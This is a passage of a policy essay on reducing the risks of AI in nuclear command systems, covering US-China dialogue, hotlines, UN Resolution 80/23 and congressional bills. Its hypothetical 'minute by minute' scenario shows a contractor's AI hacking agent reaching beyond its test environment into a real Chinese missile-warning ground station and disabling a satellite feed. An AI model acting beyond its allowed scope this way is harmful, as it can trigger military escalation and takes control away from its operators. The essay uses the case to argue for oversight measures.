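In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose talks that would include the militaries, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They believe such meetings last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Technical officials, companies and military cyber specialists would sit in subgroups to write shared definitions, agree on how to notify each other and review incidents afterwards. Existing military channels,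 including the defence telephone link, would also cover AI.

### What the Brookings and Fudan authors want

That September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific proposals about nuclear weapons in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that this work helps inform official discussions.

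Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not know this had happened. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide independently to use nuclear weapons. He would also add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

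Both rules would still allow a general to order an attack on the other side's NC3 and use AI to carry it out. Kahl proposes a stricter mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all. The difference is large on route 4, because a government that finds software in its command network has reason to panic whether a person or a program sent it. The stricter pledge is also harder to get, because military planners who want to be able to disable an enemy's nuclear forces will want to keep the option of attacking the networks that control them.

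Still, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted something close to it in a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. They promised that their forces, when operating near each other in peacetime, wouldn't interfere with command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. The rule was narrow, but it applied regardless of who or what did the interfering.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of automation. This would fix the main weakness of the Lima sentence. The negotiators could start from cases instead of a formula. For example, Washington and Beijing could each say whether an officer with two minutes to veto a warning is in control. They would learn more about each other this way than from another round of statements. They might also find that they disagree,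 which would be awkward but useful to know.

His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software may respond automatically to suspicious activity, that the other country will mistake the response for an attack, and that the exchange will escalate faster than people can follow. Neither government had publicly endorsed any of his proposals by mid-September. The two governments also lack matching offices for AI, since China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department, while in Washington responsibility is split among several agencies.

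### An intrusion, minute by minute

In a hypothetical case, an American defence contractor is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in computer networks, during a tense week in the Taiwan Strait. The agent practises on a copy of a Chinese satellite ground station, but someone has connected the test network to the internet by mistake. The real station handles data for both China's conventional forces and its missile warning.

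**Minute 0.** The agent reaches the real station through a supplier's maintenance account. No one in either government knows.

At minute 6, it changes a setting, and the feed from one warning satellite stops. The Chinese operators suspect a fault and begin checking their equipment.

**At minute 14**, security staff find an intruder and trace it to an American address. Their defensive software cuts the connection they found, but not a second one, and starts probing the machines on the other end.

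At minute 18, an American military network detects the probing and reports a Chinese attack. Each side now has real evidence that the other is inside or near its systems.

At minute 20, a commander in Beijing has to consider whether this is the start of an operation to blind China. He could send mobile missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. American satellites might see the launchers leave, and analysts in Washington would then have to explain that too.

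At minute 22, a Chinese officer uses the hotline, if there is one, to report the intrusion and ask whether it is American. Without a hotline, the foreign ministry calls the US embassy, where a diplomat who knows nothing about the intrusion starts looking for someone who does.

**At minute 25**, the American officer on the hotline doesn't know either. He can truthfully reply that he has received the message, that Washington is investigating and that he will write again by minute 40.

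Starting at minute 25, the Pentagon asks its own cyber units and the intelligence agencies, and all of them deny it. At minute 40 the officer reports, as promised, that he has nothing yet. Someone finally thinks of contractors, and at minute 50 an engineer finds the agent.

At minute 55, Washington tells Beijing what the agent is and that the contractor will shut it down at minute 60. At minute 60, the remaining traffic stops. The Chinese operators can see this in their own records, and they restore the satellite feed.

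The hotline helps most with the message at minute 55, which contains a prediction that Beijing can check without trusting Washington. The reply at minute 25 also helps, because it gives the commander a reason to wait. Because the Chinese officer reported the intrusion at minute 22, analysts in Washington already have a defensive explanation if launchers start to move.

But finding the agent took most of the hour, and a faster line to Beijing wouldn't have shortened the search. A domestic rule that contractors register dangerous tests and keep someone on call would have. The shutdown also doesn't prove innocence, since a government that had ordered the intrusion could end it on schedule too. And if China's other sensors had shown a missile attack at minute 20, the warheads would have been due to land before the engineer found anything, given the usual 15 to 30 minutes of warning. A hotline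 is useful in a slow crisis, but in a fast one a country depends on having a second warning channel and on not planning to launch within minutes.

### When nobody answers

The scenario assumes that an officer answers the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a Chinese officer would. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Junior officers have no authority to improvise, and The Straits Times quotes Freeman's explanation that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

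This is a strong objection to a telephone line between defence ministers. If the agent in the scenario had come from a Chinese laboratory and entered an American network, Beijing might have left Washington's question at minute 22 unanswered for the rest of the week, and some American officials would have taken the silence as a sign of guilt.

This argument is weaker against a written channel with fixed message forms. Freeman's account implies that Chinese officers stay silent because any answer would commit the leadership to a position. Acknowledging receipt would not do that, nor would "under investigation", one of the replies Jiang's hotline would carry. If the leadership approved both replies in advance, a duty officer could send them within minutes on his own authority. A text message also has some use when nobody replies, because someone in Beijing can still read it.

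Silence has been a problem between India and Pakistan as well as with China. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile without a warhead into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. The two countries had a military hotline and two decades of practice with notifications, yet India took two days to admit the launch publicly. Their missile test agreement didn't help because it doesn't cover cruise missiles or accidental launches.

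Regular use of the line would probably help most. Operators on the Washington-Moscow link have long exchanged test messages every hour, so they know that it works and expect a reply. Washington and Beijing could do the same and add unannounced drills in which each side must acknowledge a mock AI incident within, say, ten minutes. Good results wouldn't guarantee an answer in a real crisis, but failed drills would warn the other side that it might not get one. The two sides should also agree that an unanswered message isn't evidence of an attack. Even a line that works half the time would be worth its small cost, as long as neither side's war plans depend on it.

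### Site visits and the Shenzhen declaration

The United States and China have also held informal, preliminary talks about visiting each other's nuclear sites, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News in October 2026. One of CNN's sources said Chinese officials first raised the idea earlier that year. The two sides discussed visits to the US Energy Department's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the Americans would also be open to discussing visits to nuclear test sites. Most of the year's working-level contacts on nuclear matters took place on the sidelines of meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states.

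Former officials disagree about what the offer means. Paul Dean, who used to oversee arms control at the State Department, thinks visits would be extremely valuable and could lay the groundwork for more. Another former official suspects China likes to send positive signals before a big summit. When Trump and Xi met in September, they didn't discuss visits, and Xi showed no openness to three-way arms control.

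Visits would do little directly to reduce the risks from AI, because a visitor can see a building or a tunnel but not whether the software in a warning centre has been trained on bad data. They could, however, get technical staff from the two nuclear establishments used to talking to each other. The United States accuses China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and that kind of suspicion would get in the way of any agreement on software, which is far harder to inspect than a test site.

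On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court. The fourth, two sentences long, concerns nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a formula Reagan and Gorbachev used in 1985, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They don't set a date for the dialogue, name who will attend or mention AI.

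Kimball warned in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) that one meeting was unlikely to produce breakthroughs, but said it might start a process leading to sustained talks. That is a fair way to judge the declaration, which only promises talks and so rates zero on effectiveness until someone schedules a meeting. Still, the three governments had rarely agreed on any nuclear text, and an official who wants to propose a modest step can now point to their own president's signature. AI could enter such a dialogue as a risk like any other, perhaps by extending to China the 1971 promise to report interference with warning systems.

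### Launch notification as the next step

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests launch notification as one of the more feasible steps for the United States, Russia and China. The United States and Russia already notify each other, as do Russia and China. Only the United States and China lack such an arrangement, and much of the text for one already exists.

Notification acts on route 1. An officer who knows that a rival will test a missile on Tuesday, and knows the launch site and target area, can treat the flash on his screen as expected. Notification also helps where the warning software relies on machine learning. Real missile launches are scarce, and a notified test lets the software's owners check its reading against a known origin and target. They could find errors in peacetime that would otherwise first appear in a crisis.

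A launch notice has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message never got to the radar crews, who reported a possible missile from a submarine. Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the rocket fell into the sea. This failure is the argument for pairing a notification agreement with a risk reduction centre in China, which would pass notices straight to the duty officers and could also carry messages about AI incidents.

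China would reveal little by giving the United States notice of its large missile launches, because American satellites detect them anyway. It has already told Washington about some Pacific tests voluntarily, and it notifies Russia under a formal agreement. Its reluctance is therefore mostly about committing itself to the United States. Chinese officials have long argued that the countries with much larger arsenals bear a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm first, and a small agreement might lead to pressure for limits on a force that China is still building. They also use nuclear talks as leverage. After a round of consultations in November 2023, China suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. China's own proposal is for the five nuclear-weapon states to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons, which Washington won't accept.

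As a compromise, China could announce each test to the same list of countries, in the same form, without signing anything. That would deliver nearly all the benefit for as long as it lasted. But China could stop during a dispute, when a surprise launch would be most dangerous, and stopping would be less embarrassing than it would be under a treaty.

Britain and France could make a formal agreement easier for China to accept. Russia has long wanted them in any wider arms control talks, and including them would weaken China's complaint that the countries with the largest arsenals are singling it out. They already give notice of their missile and space launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that China hasn't joined, so they would have to do almost nothing new under a notification agreement. Risk reduction centres in London and Paris would also give them a secure line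 to Moscow. But they worry about what might follow. Both have small arsenals and prefer to discuss nuclear matters among the five nuclear-weapon states, and both fear that Washington might trade concessions on Ukraine for Russian cooperation. They and China would have less to fear from an agreement that covered only notifications and didn't limit numbers of weapons.

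## Declarations and talks among many states

A launch notification agreement among the United States, Russia and China would leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, even if Britain and France joined. It would also leave out more than 180 countries that have no nuclear weapons but would suffer from a nuclear war. Those countries can raise the subject of AI and nuclear weapons in several forums, which differ in who attends and what the participants can decide.

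| Forum | Who takes part | What they can decide | Result on AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and its First Committee | All UN members | Recommendations, by majority vote | Resolution 80/23 of December 2025 |
| UN informal exchange on military AI | UN members and non-governmental groups | Nothing, because they only exchange views | A first meeting in Geneva in June 2026 |
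| P5 process | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Joint statements, if all five agree | No joint promise of human control by the end of 2025 |
| Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The treaty's parties, so not India, Israel or Pakistan | A final document, if nobody objects | Russian and American promises in national reports in 2026 |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Governments the hosts invite, with companies and researchers | Documents that governments may endorse | A sentence on human control in 2024 |
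| Political Declaration on military AI | Governments that endorse it | Non-binding guidance | A nuclear sentence in the first draft, absent from the final text |

Of these forums, only the UN ones are open to all nine nuclear-armed states, and a majority there can only make non-binding recommendations. The P5 could change their own command systems, but any one of them can block a joint text.

### Resolution 80/23

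Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a resolution about AI in NC3, and fifteen other countries sponsored it. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons, though nuclear-armed countries once tested them in two, Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3, including any parts that use AI. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish and implement policies to this effect, and to rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks these states to tell other countries voluntarily how they do this, as far as national security allows. In the third, it stresses the need for existing disarmament bodies to develop common understandings and confidence-building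 measures. In the fourth, it puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, where Mexico could introduce a new text in autumn 2026.

This goes further than most of the national pledges, which cover only the decision to launch. Oversight of NC3 as a whole would include the software that filters warning data. But the Assembly didn't define "control" or "oversight", so a government could claim to comply because an officer sits somewhere in the chain. The word "demands" also has no legal force here, since the General Assembly can only recommend such measures.

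The second paragraph also has a gap, because "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the NPT recognises. On a strict reading, the Assembly didn't ask India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish anything.

In the preamble, the sponsors described dangers on three of the five routes: misleading outputs (route 1), less time to respond (route 2) and intrusion (route 4). They left out AI that helps a rival find submarines and the pressure to install a system because a rival might install one. Both routes would stay open even if every government complied.

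### Who voted against it, and why

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's summary of the vote. The First Committee had approved it a month earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour in the committee. According to the United Nations record of that vote, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina and Burundi, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

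Five of them (France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) even voted against the paragraph putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which also speaks for Britain and the United States, gives only one reason for their vote, that the text doesn't sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This is fair, since the sponsors acknowledged that AI might help with verification and disarmament but mentioned no benefits of AI in command systems. But in the same paragraph, the three governments repeated their 2022 promise to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They had already promised most of what the Assembly was demanding, so they seem to have objected more to other countries writing the restriction than to the restriction itself.

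The American delegation objected more bluntly to a second resolution, on military AI in general. It warned of "creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Russia made a more substantial case. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the resolution premature because countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, and any promise would be open to many interpretations. He also thought that separating AI in nuclear weapons from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that the countries with such weapons should be the main ones to discuss it. The point about definitions is correct, and applies equally to the promise on human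 judgement that Russia itself made later.

After the vote, India's delegate explained its abstention. He said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, that AI could also improve NC3, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). He added that several of the concepts lacked a common interpretation, a complaint close to Russia's.

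The day before the vote, China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan explained their votes on other nuclear resolutions, but they did not explain their votes on this one. Pakistan supported the preambular paragraph about AI's technical faults but abstained on the agenda item and the resolution as a whole, so it apparently shares the concern but does not want to pursue it at the UN. China's abstention is harder to interpret, because the preamble quotes the sentence Xi had agreed with Biden and urges other countries to make similar declarations.

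Most of America's allies abstained, including Japan, South Korea and all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons. Japan praised Mexico's work but wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia said much the same about balance but voted in favour, so at least some of the abstainers may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to vote against the United States, Britain and France.

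Mexico had tried to avoid this split by pointing out that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition in the search for agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland also voted in favour but found the text too vague about what human control requires in the nuclear field and how the follow-up would work. These criticisms are hard to address together, since a more exact text would give the nuclear-armed states more to object to.

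### The broader resolution

The second resolution, which the Netherlands and South Korea led, had much wider support. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. France, Britain and Pakistan were among the sponsors, and all three seem willing to discuss military AI with other states as long as the talks don't cover their own nuclear command systems.

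The campaign group Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* points out that the United States had voted for the previous year's version. The US was still interested in the subject, but its view of the UN's role had changed. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US delegation claimed that AI would reduce unintentional harm in conflict, raise confidence in arms control agreements and improve international stability.

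The resolution led to an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Governments and non-governmental groups discussed how military AI could affect international peace and security. An informal exchange can't adopt rules, but a country like Pakistan can use one to discuss automated decision support without first accepting a text about nuclear weapons.

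### Five states or all of them

Russia wants talks mainly among countries with nuclear weapons, and the P5 process fits that fairly well. The five nuclear-weapon states have met in this format since 2009, usually behind closed doors. They published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, with China leading the work, and in January 2022 they jointly endorsed the Reagan-Gorbachev formula on nuclear war.

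The State Department tried to get the same five states to agree on a common position on AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, then one of the department's arms control officials, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both eventually made their own promises, but separately and in different words.

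A small group has advantages. Its members own more than 95 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, and officials can speak more frankly about command systems without 180 other delegations present. The meetings also allow conversations that aren't on the agenda, such as the American and Chinese nuclear contacts of 2026.

Other countries object that the five nuclear-weapon states are discussing a danger to everyone without being accountable to anyone else. Zimbabwe told the First Committee that nuclear-weapon states should answer to the whole international community through the NPT's review conferences. This is a strong argument for publishing what the five agree on, but a weaker one for letting every country attend, because no government will explain the faults in its warning software to an open meeting. The absence of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea is a more serious weakness, since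 a false alarm in any of them could start a war.

The NPT conferences include far more countries but still don't solve that problem. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea says it has left. The conferences also need consensus to adopt a final document, and those of 2015 and 2022 both failed to adopt one. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. A dispute about another subject can therefore block a good paragraph on AI.

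In 2026, Russia and the United States put their promises of human control in national reports, which don't need any other state's consent. The conference gave both governments an occasion to state their positions in writing, which has some value even when the parties can't agree on a common text.

### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in The Hague in February 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". One passage repeated almost exactly what Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 about human control of nuclear decisions, so dozens of countries without nuclear weapons endorsed the nuclear powers' wording. China attended but didn't endorse the blueprint. Two months later, it accepted the much narrower sentence in Lima.

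The third summit, which SIPRI notes was postponed, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The American refusal was the bigger loss, because the United States had endorsed the Seoul text.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy has a similar history. The United States presented a draft at the summit in The Hague that included the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, but left that sentence out of the version it opened for endorsement in November 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, including France and Britain, but not China, Russia, India or Pakistan. Its recommendations include proper testing, trained operators and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A military that followed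 them in its conventional forces would reduce the risk on route 4, and perhaps on route 2.

The declaration's current standing is hard to judge. A government can lose interest in a non-binding text without withdrawing from it, and this one depended heavily on American officials to organise meetings and recruit endorsers. By the end of 2025, their successors were voting against a UN resolution with similar aims. The endorsements still count as promises, but none of those promises is about nuclear weapons.

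### Can a majority create a norm?

Supporters of these texts know that nobody can enforce them. They argue that broad support creates a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, and that nuclear-armed states eventually follow it because breaking it becomes embarrassing. Australia told the First Committee that the resolution sent a signal about human control and about the transparency other countries expect.

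The recent record gives them some support. In 2022 only Britain, France and the United States had promised human control of nuclear decisions. By 2026 China, India, Russia and Pakistan had made similar statements. India made its statement to the First Committee while explaining why it wouldn't support the resolution, so the vote had at least made it state a position. The same vote led the Trump administration to endorse the broad 2022 wording in October 2025, a few months before the Pentagon used a narrower version.

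But the occasion for a statement may not be the reason a government made it. China's promise followed two years of American diplomacy and came a year before the resolution. India was describing a policy it already had. None of these governments is known to have changed any software because of a UN vote.

Critics conclude that a resolution the nuclear-armed states reject does not change their command systems. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, consider the opposition unsurprising and think it has entrenched existing concerns about regulating how these states use nuclear weapons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, hampered by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

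Nuclear-armed states can also actively resist a norm. In the same explanation of vote, France, Britain and the United States refused to accept that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes in any way to customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states do and regard as obligatory. Russia similarly warned that it wouldn't take part in a new UN group of experts on verifying disarmament, and that any future talks including Russia would have to redo the group's work from the beginning. If Russia treated a UN definition of human control this way, the definition would have little effect on Russian missiles.

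### The record on nuclear testing

Nuclear testing is a good test of both arguments, because some governments rejected the agreements against it and we know what they did next.

In 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear tests after an American hydrogen bomb had exposed Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew to fallout. In 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them to underground tests. France and China rejected the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, under pressure from its Pacific neighbours, and China held its last atmospheric test in 1980, so both eventually did what the treaty required without ever signing it.

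Underground tests took longer to end. The Soviet Union held its last one in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. France resumed testing in the Pacific in 1995 and planned eight explosions, but stopped at six after worldwide protests and boycotts. China's last declared test was in July 1996, two months before the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

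India, whose prime minister had first proposed the halt, refused to sign. It tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Both countries faced sanctions, and neither has announced a test since. North Korea is the clear exception, having tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several haven't, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet Britain, France and India told the First Committee in 2025 that they were keeping their voluntary moratoria, and six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for that year's resolution in support of the treaty. The resolution passed by 172 votes to 1. The United States, which isn't seeking ratification, cast the only vote against. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) described several paragraphs as inconsistent with US policy or still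 under review. The day before the vote, Trump had announced that he was ordering the Pentagon to start testing on an equal basis with other countries. The norm against testing took four decades to build, and these US actions show that it can weaken.

The critics' claim is wrong as a general rule. France, China and India all rejected a text and later moved closer to following it. But the change took years, and each country first carried out the tests it thought it needed. The older nuclear powers also had less and less need for the tests they gave up, because they had data from hundreds of explosions and could replace some further tests with computer simulations.

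The critics have a stronger case on AI in command systems than on nuclear tests, because violations are harder to detect. Seismic stations around the world can detect an underground explosion, so a government that breaks the norm against testing knows that others will find out. France lost wine sales over its tests, and India and Pakistan lost aid and loans. Nobody outside the Pentagon or the Russian general staff would notice if an engineer raised the threshold of a warning filter or removed an officer from a step in the chain, so the prospect of embarrassment won't deter such changes.

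The norm also needs a clear line, which is harder to draw for human control than for nuclear testing. It is usually clear whether a country has exploded a nuclear device, although governments argue about very small tests. Human control comes in degrees, so a government can automate a little more each year without crossing an obvious boundary.

A norm against AI in nuclear decisions is therefore most likely to influence acts that other countries can see, such as publishing a doctrine, as the Assembly asked, or fielding an openly autonomous weapon. According to the American delegation, Russia was testing its Poseidon drone while the First Committee was meeting in 2025. A stronger norm would at least make such a programme harder to defend diplomatically. I don't expect the same pressure to improve a warning centre's software for a long time, if ever.

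Even so, a resolution is highly feasible by the earlier criteria, though not very effective, and it doesn't require anyone to give up a safeguard or delay a bilateral agreement. The main danger is that diplomats spend years improving a text and treat its adoption as an achievement in itself.

### What needs many states

Most of the useful measures don't require talks among many states. One government can add a second warning channel on its own, and two can set up a hotline. The case for a larger forum is strongest when smaller ones don't include all the relevant countries, or when those countries need to agree on definitions.

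Both Russia and India complained that countries don't share definitions. This may partly be an excuse, but other governments could remove it. A definition of human control negotiated by 193 delegations would probably be too vague to help, so, as with Washington and Beijing, it would be better to start with cases. The First Committee could ask every nuclear-armed state the same few questions, such as whether a person sees warning data before software summarises it and what happens if an officer doesn't respond in time. Governments could answer in general terms without revealing how their systems work. Differences between the answers would show where a definition is needed, and a refusal to answer would at least be public. The five could then draft the definitions, as they did with their glossary, and show them to the other four before publication.

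India and Pakistan give the best reason for a wider forum. They have their own hotline and notification agreements, but India also plans against China, and China plans against the United States. India is unlikely to accept a limit on AI that doesn't bind China, and Pakistan is unlikely to accept one that doesn't bind India. A bilateral deal can cover only one of these rivalries. India and Pakistan are outside both the P5 process and the NPT, and India told the First Committee that there was no question of its joining the NPT as a non-nuclear state.

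A UN group of governmental experts could include all four countries, along with some that have no nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to set up. The United States voted against the group on verification because of its cost, and Russia refuses to work with that group. A smaller meeting that India or another country hosts outside the UN might be easier to arrange, as long as it starts with incident reporting and testing methods and does not cover the size of arsenals.

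America's non-nuclear allies have more direct influence, although they made little use of it in the First Committee. Parts of the American warning system are on their territory, including a large radar in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and a ground station in Australia that relays data from missile-warning satellites. These governments can reasonably ask what software processes the data and whether an officer can still see the original signal. They can ask privately, as partners whose consent the United States needs, and NATO already has a Nuclear Planning Group in which every member except France takes part. A standard for warning data agreed among allies would cover fewer countries than a General Assembly resolution, but it would apply to equipment that is in use.

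## Domestic law, safety standards and suppliers' terms

If Denmark asks the United States what software handles the data from the radar in Greenland, the answer will depend mostly on rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself and can rewrite. A law would be harder to change, because it stays in force after the government that passed it leaves office, and a later president would need the legislature to repeal it. The American wording on human control, by contrast, changed twice in 2026 without a vote in Congress. A legislature can also use the budget to ban spending on particular systems, and it can require the military to report what it has installed.

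But reporting duties can weaken over time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a clause in the House of Representatives' defence bill that would require a report on American nuclear forces, including their command systems, every four years instead of every two.

### What Congress proposed and what it passed

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023). It would prohibit spending funds available in any fiscal year on using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for a launch. Most governments avoid defining meaningful human control, but the bill defines it as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time,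 location and manner of use.

The bill used the definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as it stood when the bill became law, so the Pentagon couldn't have escaped the ban by editing the directive later. This precaution was sensible, because in June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

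The definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The fully automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet designers considered might have fallen outside the ban, because people would have selected its targets years earlier. The bill also did not address software that warns of an attack.

Five Republicans and 20 Democrats co-sponsored the House version, but AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists no action after the bill was introduced, and it expired at the end of that Congress.

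The provision that Congress did pass, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, is much weaker. The text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with a "sense of Congress" (an opinion without legal force) that AI could strengthen early warning and communications but needs particular care. It then states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

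A statement of policy is worth somewhat more than an opinion, because officials can cite it when arguing about a new system and it remains in law when the president changes. But Congress wrote "should" and set no penalty, spending limit or duty to report. The part about human action concerns how crews carry out the president's decision, so software could still influence what the president hears before deciding.

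Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, overstates its effect in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by claiming that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. The statute didn't require a process for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. Two months after the act became law, 30 specialists at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) knew of no American process or metrics for doing so. They had no access to classified material, so a secret process may have existed.

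### The bills of 2026

Pentagon policy on AI changed quickly in 2026, and several senators responded with bills. The first, from Senator Elissa Slotkin in March, was the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). It would let the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year, with notice to Congress within five days, but not its nuclear ban. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act.

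| Text | Status in late November 2026 | Operative words | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey-Lieu bill, 2023 | Expired | "None of the funds" may pay for it | Prohibition through the budget |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Law | AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy |
| Slotkin bill, March 2026 | Not enacted | No AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" | Prohibition |
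| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Not enacted | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Prohibition |

Sending the president's order to a submarine is part of executing a launch, so Slotkin's wording, which refers to "execution", might forbid software that finds a working channel for the order, while the committee's wording, which refers to a "decision", would allow it. Like the narrower pledges, neither covers software that assesses a warning or recommends a strike.

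Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have gone further by covering nuclear targeting. Liang describes this provision as a ban on using AI for targeting, while Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes it as a rule that AI may support human judgement but not replace it. Under that rule, software could still draft a target list for an officer to approve. The committee left nuclear targeting out of its draft.

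The committee's less dramatic provisions may do more to address the five routes. According to Liang, they would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, tests against adversaries who adapt, and a repository of failures and near misses. Another section would require the Pentagon to assess whether AI erodes its users' skills, a problem that is part of route 2 (hurried reliance on machines). The committee wrote these duties mainly for autonomous weapons and the use of force, so it is unclear how far they would apply to missile warning. The office that would do the testing also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

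The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents as the first statutory framework for AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The draft is not an attempt to slow the military down either. The bill would direct the Pentagon to maximise its adoption of AI, and would require a manual override only until a system was about as reliable as a crewed one. This could worsen route 5 (hasty adoption) if testing fell behind.

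The House would leave more to the Pentagon. Its bill would require the department to revise Directive 3000.09 itself and extend it to mission planning. That would be a "big change," as Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, but the department could still write a loose rule.

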